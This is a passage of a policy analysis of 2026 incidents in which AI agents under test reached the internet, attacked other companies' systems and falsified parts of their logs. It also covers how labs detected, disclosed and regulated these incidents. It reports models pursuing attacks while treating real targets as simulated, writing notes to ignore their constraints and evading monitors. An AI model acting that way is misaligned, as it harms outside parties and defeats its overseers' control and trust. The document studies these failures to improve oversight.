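| Case | Who ran the test environment | Why the model could reach the internet |
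|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four breaches | Irregular | A connection was open by mistake |
| Google's three breaches | Irregular | A connection was open by mistake |
| Meta's breach, and an OpenAI case reported on 4 August | Irregular | The same issue, according to Irregular |
| Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI | Agents broke through the barriers |
| Unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5, reported on 4 August | UK AI Security Institute, a government body | The testers had allowed it |

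The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) also links Irregular to the attack on Hugging Face. This appears to be a mistake, because OpenAI's report describes the tests involved as running on OpenAI's own systems. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* treats OpenAI's case at Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

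Irregular's description of the incidents as "one issue" may also be too simple. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single scenario, in which an imaginary company had the same name as a real one. But Anthropic says its first three breaches happened in three different scenarios, and only one of the three companies that Gemini broke into shared its name with an imaginary one. The cases have a contractor and an unintended internet connection in common, but the shared name explains only some of them. Irregular has an obvious reason to count one issue, just as a critic has a reason to count each breach, and definitions of an incident do not yet settle which count is right.

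Preventing these breaches would have taken little imagination. Someone needed to check before each test that the internet connection was closed, and Anthropic acknowledges that this would have helped. Irregular usually checks that its invented names don't belong to real companies, but it missed this one. The two companies had also misunderstood each other about whether the tests had internet access. As at Browns Ferry, the hazard came from a connection between parts.

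Anthropic's broader planning also lacked foresight. In spring 2026, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work because it expected more capable models to create new dangers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that this work overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company had thought about attackers breaking into its systems and its own models escaping from them, but had given much less thought to tests run on a contractor's computers.

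The breaches were also hard to spot. They occurred in six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If Anthropic's staff had read 1,000 of the transcripts at random, they would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of the six. Irregular adds that the harmful actions usually came late in a run, often after hundreds of steps. It also says that ordinary monitoring tools are of little use in a hacking test because they flag nearly everything a model does.

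### Whether earlier notice would have helped

Faster detection of the breaches at Irregular would have achieved more than faster sharing. Nobody could have warned other labs in spring, because nobody had noticed the breaches. If Anthropic had spotted its January breach at the time, a check of Irregular's connections would probably have prevented the later breaches, including Google's in May.

Information spread quickly after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic found its first three breaches three days later and told Irregular three days after that. By the end of July, Irregular had informed the other labs and fixed the problem. In the model by Gordon and colleagues, a firm that learns from a rival puts in less effort. Anthropic put in more, because it knew from OpenAI's disclosure where to look. This is only one example, and Anthropic also had its reputation to consider, since people were bound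 to ask whether Claude had done the same.

Rep. Casar's office points out in a letter from the US House of Representatives that the April breach went undetected for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught it. The January breach, which Anthropic disclosed separately, went undetected for more than six months.

If OpenAI had published what its team saw around 26 May, Anthropic could have started its search eight weeks sooner. That would have been too late to prevent the breaches in January and April, and perhaps Google's, but it could have prevented any later ones. However, OpenAI's staff had seen agents misuse an internal service, and other labs might have taken a report of this as one more example of models cheating.

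Google learned of its breaches at the end of July and told the three companies, but saw no need to announce them publicly because Gemini had not damaged the companies' systems. Irregular, which knew about all the cases, held back its report until its customers had commented. By then it had fixed the fault, so the delay probably did not cause more breaches in its tests. But Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, notes that Google had been one of the only labs with no disclosed lapse. For seven weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Google's record looked better than its rivals' partly because it had not disclosed its breaches.

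In the Australian case, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI found out in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access and between 10 and 40 days after finding out. In July, by contrast, OpenAI had told Hugging Face on the same day it made the connection. Hugging Face already knew about the attack and had evidence to compare, which made the facts easier to confirm. But an agency that doesn't know about an intrusion can't search its own records or warn the people affected.

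The agents accessed the portal about three weeks after OpenAI's team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. Acting on that warning might have prevented the access, if both incidents came from the same kind of test or training run.

### How the accounts changed

In its first report in July, Anthropic described its breaches as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. The models had repeatedly called the real internet a simulation in their written reasoning, and Anthropic took this as evidence of what they believed. Anthropic withdrew that conclusion in a later assessment, which found that the models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them carry on, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly. The company now says it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had written.

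It changed its mind after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence. When researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its targets might be real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Reruns also undermined the most encouraging detail in the July report. An experimental model had stopped its attack after recognising that its target was real, and Anthropic had cautiously suggested that newer models might behave better. When researchers restarted that model from earlier points in the same run, it usually kept attacking. Google likewise emphasises that Gemini stopped in all three of its breaches, but those three cases do not show how often Gemini would stop if Google reran the tests.

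Anthropic's first search also missed a breach. The company found the January case only after it began collecting transcripts for METR and discovered a set that the search had left out. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found nothing else as serious. This second search was much wider, but it depended on a model judging the behaviour of closely related models.

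Outsiders can also find what a company's own account leaves unclear. OpenAI writes that none of the agents' attempts to manipulate their records affected the logs shown to its scorers and monitors. Wijk and colleagues report that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained small parts that agents had falsified. The two statements may refer to different records, but someone who read only OpenAI's report would not know about the possible discrepancy.

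Nobody can rank the labs from these reports, any more than they could rank hospital wards by recorded errors. Anthropic has published how many runs it searched, so outsiders can calculate a rate of breaches, but a lab that reports none may not have looked. OpenAI's alarm of 27 June also stands out more in hindsight, and the decision not to stop the test would be easier to judge if OpenAI had said how many similar alarms had turned out to be harmless.

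The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what METR thinks a full inquiry should cover, including what caused the behaviour and whether the lab's remedies would work. METR expects such an inquiry to take weeks or months. Its agreement with Anthropic comes closer to this than its six days at OpenAI did. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the breaches, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

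### What the labs changed

OpenAI's main organisational change is a rule that staff are expected to pause an activity after an alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring systems will alert security and research staff, ideally within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most serious alerts will page someone at any hour. Under this rule, the 27 June test, which continued because nobody had seen a need to stop it, would have continued only if somebody could show that the alarm was mistaken. A rule like this would have helped the shuttle engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia, although it also means stopping many harmless tests.

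The company is also defining which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part in the response and who may stop a test or let it resume. These changes deal mostly with authority and coordination. The company acknowledges that its agents' behaviour fitted neither its safety nor its security categories, so specialists in both areas could overlook a warning. According to The Irish Times, OpenAI also paused development of its models for two weeks.

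Anthropic paused its hacking tests with outside partners and resumed them once the partners had new rules. Under these rules, tests should have no internet access by default, and partners must confirm this before each test. Partners should also check that every task has a solution, because models often look for other routes when a task is impossible. Instructions must tell the model what it may and may not do. For example, "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone leaves a connection open, but "You do not have internet access" becomes false. Anthropic also paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks and built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape.

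Both labs say their new monitoring would have caught much of what happened. OpenAI believes its system would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. Such claims are easier to make about a known incident than about a future one, and Anthropic's results are a reason for caution. Its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its own incidents. But another new monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 breach because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as unreal.

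Most of these measures guard against a repeat of past failures, and fewer look for failures that nobody has listed. OpenAI plans audits to discover new kinds of misbehaviour, and Irregular is setting up a team to challenge its own assumptions. The research on dissent suggests that this team should include people with sincere doubts. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a hacking exercise that gives mixed signs of whether it is real and has no permitted solution. They had never included one before, and the company expects that other gaps remain.

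Anthropic also used other organisations' incidents to imagine what its own models might do. It deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating, then tested it in simulations based partly on the attack on Hugging Face and the case at the UK AI Security Institute. The model tried to break out and attack other systems, but Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. But in a later simulation of Anthropic's own incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates predict behaviour outside a simulation.

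## Sharing incident reports across AI labs

Anthropic began searching its test records in July 2026 because OpenAI had just announced that its agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. An AI lab can publish a warning, as OpenAI did, report to a regulator, or tell its rivals in private. Its reasons to speak up or keep quiet are different for each route.

| | Report to a regulator | Private report to rivals | Publication |
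|---|---|---|---|
| Example | California's incident law | Frontier Model Forum agreement | OpenAI's July announcement |
| What prompts it | An event that fits a legal definition | The lab's own judgement | The lab's own judgement or outside pressure |
| Who learns of the danger | Officials | Other members | Everyone, including attackers |
| What the lab may gain | It avoids a penalty | Rivals share in return | It earns trust and tells the story first |
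| What the lab may lose | Officials may investigate it | Rivals may learn its secrets | Customers may leave or victims may sue |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that companies will tell each other less if doing so can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. The Forum is a non-profit that AI companies support, and its members have an interest in this argument because they would bear that duty. But the argument has some outside support, since the FAA's own reporting programme failed to win trust for a similar reason.

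### What labs tell each other

The Frontier Model Forum runs a private channel for its six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent about a year working with the members' experts and lawyers to define what the agreement should cover.

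The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that members share: flaws in models, such as ways to get round their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to break into a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with weapons or acting autonomously. Members may use what they learn only for safety and security, for example to improve their tests or fix a weakness of their own.

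This limit should make members less afraid of giving away trade secrets, but it is probably hard to enforce, because an engineer who learns why a rival's model misbehaved can't forget it when she returns to improving her own product. A lab can protect itself better by leaving how it built the model out of its reports. The imaginary lab could report that its agent tried an expired key in 3 of 4,000 runs without revealing anything about the agent's training.

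The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, says members had shared security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safeguards. In May, the Forum added that this sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies. Neither document gives the number of reports or describes a particular improvement. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had said the details of how the agreement was used were unclear, and outsiders still cannot tell whether members share their most embarrassing failures or mainly attacks by other people.

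The three categories could also narrow what members look for. An agent that switches off a check might count as a flaw or as a sign of autonomy. An internet connection that a contractor left open fits the categories less well, since it is neither a fault in a model nor an attack on one. Yet that open connection led to the breaches in Irregular's tests, which involved four of the Forum's six members. According to public accounts, the other labs heard about it from Irregular.

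The Forum says its narrow scope brings together the teams that work on each problem and spares them irrelevant messages. This helps, but the fault-tree experiments suggest that people who work from a short list will hardly notice what it omits. The Forum could add a category for reports that fit nowhere else. Someone would have to read those reports regularly, or they would be neglected, as unfamiliar near misses can be when airlines file them under "other".

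Competition law is another obstacle. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports lawyers' warnings that coordination between the largest labs could count as restricting output under American law. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested that the government consider an exemption for safety work. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, thinks the labs don't need one. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, worries that the leading labs could use calls for stricter safety to set the rules for everyone else and so protect their lead.

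The legal risk probably depends on what the labs share. A lab that hears about a stray key can go on selling its model, so the warning doesn't restrict output. An agreement to delay all releases until every lab has fixed the problem does, even if it is a good idea. But where the law is unclear, a cautious lawyer may hold back the harmless warning too. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under competition and export-control law.

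Gomez's objection applies more to standards than to warnings. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If such a body also handled incident reports, smaller labs would have to get their warnings from a group their largest rivals control.

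### What the law makes labs report

In California, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to capture the most advanced models. They have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
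- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Lawyers could dispute whether a danger that nobody had imagined was foreseeable.

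Only the last kind of incident can be a near miss, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to produce the deception. The imaginary lab would probably not have to report its three runs, because nobody was hurt and trying an old key is not clearly deception. If the testers planted a working key to see whether the agent would hide what it did, the exception for tests would apply.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports. Jonathan Snow, an official there, told a hearing in August 2026 that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. That conclusion isn't obvious from the text of the law. Some of the agents had falsified parts of their records, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But to meet the threshold, the state would also have needed to find that the agents' behaviour showed a materially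 higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI later asked California for a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

A developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. These periods start at discovery, so a lab that never searches its records can't miss a deadline. Even if the law had covered Anthropic's January breach, no deadline would have started until the company found the breach more than six months later.

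A broader definition would have made more difference in OpenAI's case. If California had required reports of unauthorised internet access, the state would have learned by about 10 June what OpenAI's staff saw in late May, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

Other labs might still have heard nothing. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the state may pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the list does not include rival labs. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law. The text of the law published by Counsel Stack also requires the Office of Emergency Services to send its own report to the Legislature and the governor, which might spread some lessons more widely.

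Large developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These could contain early warnings that fall outside the definition of an incident. But the law restricts reports on internal use to staff with a "specific need to know", the kind of rule that the 9/11 Commission criticised. An official who handles power failures might recognise a pattern that others miss, although every extra reader makes a leak more likely.

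New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes. The European Union has its own reporting rules, and OpenAI notified European authorities about the attack on Hugging Face. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that these rules do not require independent investigations or routine sharing of lessons across the industry. A lab can therefore meet its legal duties in California and Europe without any other lab learning what went wrong.

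### What reaches the public

Labs outside the Forum, and anyone else who uses the models, can learn about incidents only if the reports are published. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a voluntary framework for publishing cases in which its models act without authorisation, coordinate with each other or evade oversight. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* describes some of the first six reports. One unreleased model wrote instructions in its own notes to ignore its normal constraints. Another agent uploaded files to the internet, without asking the user, because it needed something to cite.

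Both cases are useful to anyone trying to imagine what an agent might do next, and neither would clearly count as a critical safety incident under California law. But OpenAI chose which cases to publish. If it publishes only cases it has already understood and fixed, readers will get a reassuring picture of how well labs handle such problems.

Public incident databases gather cases from many sources, so they depend less on any one company. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe still worried that developers advertise successes and leave out failures. Entries often record an incident without explaining which tools or abilities the AI system used. Reporters may also disagree about the damage, or about whether a person or an AI system caused it. These databases can help scenario writers find ideas, but the number of entries is a poor guide to how common a failure is.

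Details that help a tester can also help an attacker. The participants therefore favoured tiered disclosure, sharing general lessons widely and sensitive details with trusted technical bodies. The imaginary lab could announce that agents may find keys in log files, while giving only vetted testers the exact instructions that make its agent look for them. Jackson and colleagues add that the structure of a danger, meaning how one step leads to the next, may be more useful to others than the exact numbers. The structure is also often less sensitive.

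Some dangers don't involve a lab that could report them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that freely available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Anyone can run such models on their own machines, so Matias and Zhang call for independent incident reporting. California lets members of the public report critical incidents but requires officials to review only the reports from developers.

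### Whether labs should have to report near misses

GovAI wants mandatory incident reporting that includes near misses in training, testing and internal use. The Frontier Model Forum thinks near misses are better shared voluntarily, because overly broad duties could make serious cases harder to spot and discourage companies from volunteering early warning signs. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* counts events that "could have caused harm" as incidents, but a legal duty needs a much more precise definition.

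The Forum is right that the volume of reports could be a problem. If Anthropic had sent a regulator all 9.2 million transcripts that its scan flagged, it would have filed about 85 times as many reports as NASA's aviation system received in 2019.

A narrower duty would avoid this. It could require labs to report an event only if, without luck or an unrelated barrier, it would have harmed someone outside the company or disabled a safeguard. The expired key would qualify, and one report could cover all three runs. This definition still requires imagination, because someone has to work out what the agent could have done with a valid key. A lab that gives the question little thought would find fewer events to report.

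The argument for requiring labs to report incidents is that they can otherwise stay silent, as Google did at first about its breaches. But compulsory reporting can also make labs search less for incidents if each report harms them, as in the economic models of sharing. GovAI therefore proposes piloting a safe harbour to protect companies that report early and candidly. It also wants rules on what data labs must preserve, so that investigators are not limited to what a company chose to keep.

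Jackson and colleagues also ask what happens to a lab that discloses a danger before anyone has a remedy. If the danger then causes harm, the lab's report proves that it knew. Without legal protection, the lab's lawyers have reason to prefer that nobody writes the scenario down. But a lab with complete immunity could report a fault and leave it unrepaired. Regulators could therefore set conditions on labs' protection, as the FAA does for its waiver. For example, the protection could expire unless the lab fixes the problem within a set time. This would fit GovAI's recommendation that regulators check whether developers carry out their plans for fixing failures.

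A regulator can promise not to impose its own penalties, but customers might still sue and other governments might investigate. In June, Meserole also asked for clarity about when the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily gave government agencies.

On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small international pilot for AI incident reports, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. It would collect near misses from governments and businesses that use the models, as well as from the companies that build them. These users may see failures that no developer does, for example when one company's agent confuses another's software.

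Participating countries would begin by agreeing on common categories and on what information to share. This would make reports easier to compare but could leave out details that fit no category. Including a free-text description of the event in every report would reduce that risk. Bringing the labs themselves into the scheme may be harder. About 30 countries have backed a wider call for oversight of advanced AI that includes shared reporting of serious incidents. According to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, the United States and China are not among them, although the labs in this year's known cases are American.

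### A registry of plans for imagined failures

Incident reports start from something that has happened, whereas Mengesha's proposed Scenario Response Registry would start from scenarios. An independent panel with rotating members would choose a set of possible failures. Labs, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan for them. Each plan would set out what would make the organisation act, what it would do, and what money and staff it had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and point out gaps.

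Suppose the panel describes an agent, used by hundreds of companies, that begins to switch off safety checks with stray keys. The imaginary lab plans to suspend the agent once a cloud provider confirms this. The cloud provider plans to search its logs once the lab asks. A hospital that relies on the agent needs six hours to go back to working by hand. Each plan is sensible alone, but together they would leave the lab and the cloud provider waiting for each other, and the hospital would then lose the agent without notice.

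A near-miss report would not reveal this problem, because the problem concerns a response nobody has yet had to make. Richard Clarke's 1998 exercise uncovered a similar gap in the Pentagon's procedures but did not close it. Mengesha's authority would suggest improvements to the plans, but it would need further power, or strong incentives, to make anyone adopt them.

Mengesha suggests several incentives besides the forfeited bonds. Organisations with better plans might get lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or a better chance of government contracts. But an assessor can grade a plan more easily than an organisation's ability to carry it out. Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file detailed plans they cannot or do not intend to follow. Regular exercises would help, especially if the organisers did not announce the scenario in advance.

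Labs have other reasons to resist sharing their plans. Mengesha argues that vague commitments leave a company more room to bargain with regulators and competitors, while written triggers limit what its managers can do under pressure. Competition law could also be a bigger obstacle to sharing plans than to sharing incident reports, because rivals could learn about future supply from a company's plan to stop selling a model under certain conditions. Mengesha would allow access to the plans to be restricted even if the scenarios were public. A public authority might then tell two companies that their plans conflict without showing either the other's full plan.

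The registry gives the panel much of the work of imagining failures. Panel members don't lose a bonus if a frightening scenario delays a release, but they can't see the labs' test logs, so they may never think of a stray key. If labs treat the panel's scenarios as a complete list of dangers, they will look less for others. Mengesha recognises that the set of scenarios may be too narrow, that companies or officials may try to influence it, and that filed plans may give false confidence. He proposes updating the set after exercises and real incidents, so the registry would also depend on somebody reporting them.

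A sharing scheme could start small. Mengesha's minimum version needs only a few scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. He thinks local or two-country registries with compatible procedures are more realistic than a single global one.

### Several risk models and a neutral centre

Jackson and colleagues focus on estimating how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. The 22 experts at their workshop broadly expected that AI would need several independently developed risk models instead of one. Such a model breaks the path to a disaster into steps and assigns numbers to them. Europe's code of practice for AI developers calls for such modelling with "state of the art" methods but does not define them.

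Suppose three groups estimate the yearly chance that an agent with a stray key will cause a serious accident at 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent. The average is 3.7 per cent, which matches none of the estimates and comes almost entirely from the highest. But if all three groups find from their models that short-lived keys reduce the danger more than extra monitoring does, a lab can act on that. Jackson and colleagues argue more generally that agreement on which measure works best may matter more than agreement on the size of the risk.

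The workshop discussed a central body that would combine the models, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change draws on independent climate research. Participants knew that the panel's need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer cautious estimates, and that its reports have tended to understate the pace of warming. AI companies would have strong commercial reasons to press for low estimates too. The body could make such pressure easier to see by publishing each group's result before negotiating a summary.

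Using several models helps only if their errors differ. The workshop also considered building models from shared parts, such as a common list of steps in an attack, and using language models in place of scarce experts. Both would save time and make results easier to compare. But groups that use the same list or consult the same language model could agree because they have all missed the same danger. Jackson and colleagues call replacing experts with language models circular, because the estimate comes from the same class of systems that is being assessed.

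Weather forecasters can give more weight to models that did well in the past because they soon find out whether it rained. Nobody can score models of AI catastrophes in this way. Near misses would provide a partial check, but Jackson and colleagues report that these are not well documented. Weighting models of AI risk is therefore another proposal that would work better with good incident reports.

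Participants wanted a trusted body outside government and industry to collect such information, and pointed to NASA's aviation reporting system. Meserole recommends strengthening existing channels instead, because companies already trust them and new institutions take time to build. The Forum's channel already exists, but smaller companies and the public may not trust a body that the largest labs support, especially to report a pattern that embarrasses its members. A neutral centre could take reports from the Forum as well as from other labs, contractors and users.

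| | Scenario Response Registry | Independent risk models | Confidential near-miss reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people share | Plans for responding | Estimates of probability and harm | Facts about events |
| Who imagines the failure | An independent panel | Each group of modellers | Staff and analysts who ask what might have followed |
| What it helps to coordinate | Who acts, and when | Which dangers to tackle first | What other labs check |
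| Main weakness | Organisations may not be able to carry out their plans | The models may share a blind spot | Some failures give no early sign |

### Sharing facts before interpretations

Whatever channel labs use, they have to decide how much of their own explanation to send with the facts. The group experiments suggest that labs could share facts immediately and exchange interpretations later. That inference comes from small groups of people solving puzzles, and nobody has tested it on rival AI labs.

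Under such an arrangement, a lab would send out a short statement within days describing what the agent did, what it had access to, how often this happened and what stopped it. Staff at each lab would then write down what they thought it meant for their own models, and the labs would compare these interpretations two weeks later. California's incident reports already resemble the short statement. They must include the date, a short description, whether the incident involved internal use and why it qualifies, but not a full explanation of the cause. A developer can amend its report when it learns more. The Forum warns that deadlines that assume a finished analysis lead to unreliable reports.

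The incidents of 2026 give some reason to wait. Anthropic first described its breaches as an operational failure, then withdrew that account. Labs that accepted it might have checked their internet connections but made no changes to their models. A lab that had heard only OpenAI's view of why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face might have hidden its test answers more carefully but kept its impossible tasks.

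Labs could never fully separate facts from theories, since a lab's choice of which log entries to send already depends on a theory of what matters. The Forum also complains of information that arrives without context, and a bare list of facts could leave a small lab with no idea what to do. Labs should therefore send urgent instructions, such as "check that this connection is closed", with the facts. Competition between labs could make sharing worse, as it did in the hidden-profile experiments.

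Unlike the people in those experiments, labs could test an interpretation by sharing a sealed copy of the test environment, including the log files and the stray key, and each running its own models in it. If one lab's agent used the key and another's ignored it, the labs would have new evidence to explain and would not have to rely on each other's opinions. Someone would first have to remove trade secrets and anything an attacker could use, which could take longer than writing a report.
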